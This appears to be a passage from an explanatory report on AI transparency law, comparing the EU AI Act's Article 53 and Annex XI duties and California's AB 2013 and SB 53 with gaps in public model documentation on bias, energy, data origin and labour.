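One non-profit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that better reporting would take legislation. Some legislation now exists, mainly for large general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guideline, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 computing operations and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Most of the small models on Hugging Face would fall well below that computing threshold.

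The central European provision is Article 53 of the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, developers have separate duties to three audiences:

- Authorities can request technical documentation about the model, its training and its test results.
- Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
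- The public must have access to a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, written to an official template.

Developers also need a policy for complying with copyright law. The first two duties don't apply to models with a free and open-source licence and published weights, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The summary of training content is compulsory for open models too.

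Annex XI of the Act (European Union, 2024) sets out the minimum contents of the documents for authorities. They include how the developer obtained and selected its data, methods to detect identifiable biases where applicable, the computing resources used for training, and "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the energy figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

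Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documents for authorities and business customers. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show compliance another way. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

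California has put more emphasis on publication. Its training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems intended for public use in the state. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data, including how they acquired it and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. According to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

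SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

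### Which missing issues remain voluntary

The table compares these duties with the gaps that researchers have found in public documentation.

| Issue | Required for EU authorities or business customers | Required for the public | Still voluntary to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Methods to detect bias in data, where applicable | Nothing specific | Test results for different groups |
| Privacy | How the developer obtained and selected data | Whether the data include personal information (California) | Tests of whether the model reveals it |
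| Origin of data | How the developer obtained and selected data | Summaries of training data (EU and California) | Reasons for choosing or excluding sources |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption | Nothing specific | Energy, carbon and water figures |
| Misuse | Risk assessment for models with systemic risk | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments (SB 53) | Warnings about ordinary fraud or sexual deepfakes |
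| Labour | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Pay, location and working conditions |

Labour is the clearest omission from the legal duties in the table. A developer could comply with all of them and publish nothing about the people who label its data. If companies mainly report what regulation or customers demand, as the interviewees suggested, these laws give them little reason to disclose more about these workers.

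The law may give regulators more information about bias and energy without giving the public any more. The energy duty took effect in August 2025, but most companies in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published no key environmental information. Those companies may all have had the required figures ready for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, so not publishing them isn't evidence that a company broke the law.

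In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. Article 53 partly follows this approach by requiring different disclosures for different audiences. But people worried about a data centre's electricity use, and groups that a biased model might harm, receive only the training summary.

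Even regulators may receive energy figures they can't compare. Annex XI doesn't make clear whether "the model" includes failed runs and experiments, which can take up most of the computing time, as they did for Olmo 3. One company could count only the final training run while another counted everything, and the more thorough company would look worse. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted on how to measure energy over a model's whole life, including daily use. Article 53 allows the Commission to set common methods.

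Recent system cards have long chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which match the risks covered by SB 53 and the European rules on systemic risk fairly closely. The laws can't be the whole explanation, because some companies published tests for these risks before either law took effect. But the laws make it harder for a company to drop those chapters, whereas it can shorten its section on social bias without breaching SB 53.

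### What training data summaries leave out

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) criticises the public summaries of training data, arguing that a list of what went into a dataset doesn't explain why it went in. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training, but outsiders don't know how these programs find pages or decide which to collect first. Orr cites research in which such choices favoured older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. A summary that mentions "publicly available web pages" could describe a dataset skewed towards such sites or a much more balanced one.

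Orr also argues that dataset documentation usually turns a messy process into a tidy story after the event. This makes the choices look inevitable, so people who might object to them don't see that there were alternatives. A law that required developers to explain their reasons would have the same problem, because a company could write a neat justification afterwards. Records made during development would be better evidence. Winecoff and Bogen recommend keeping such records because the information can be very hard to reconstruct later.

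The early Californian disclosures are often too vague to show what the data contain. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. According to Orr, copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included, and it doesn't say explicitly whether the data contain private information. Orr's article is an opinion piece that examines only one company's statement in detail, so it can't show how many developers have complied.

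Companies also have legal reasons to say little. Copyright owners have sued AI developers over training data, and a detailed list of that data could help them find grounds for more claims. xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

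There has been less time to judge compliance in Europe. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Those powers could improve the public summaries of training data, since anyone can compare the summaries with the official template. The powers are less likely to make energy figures or bias checks public, because Article 53 requires authorities to keep the documentation they obtain confidential.
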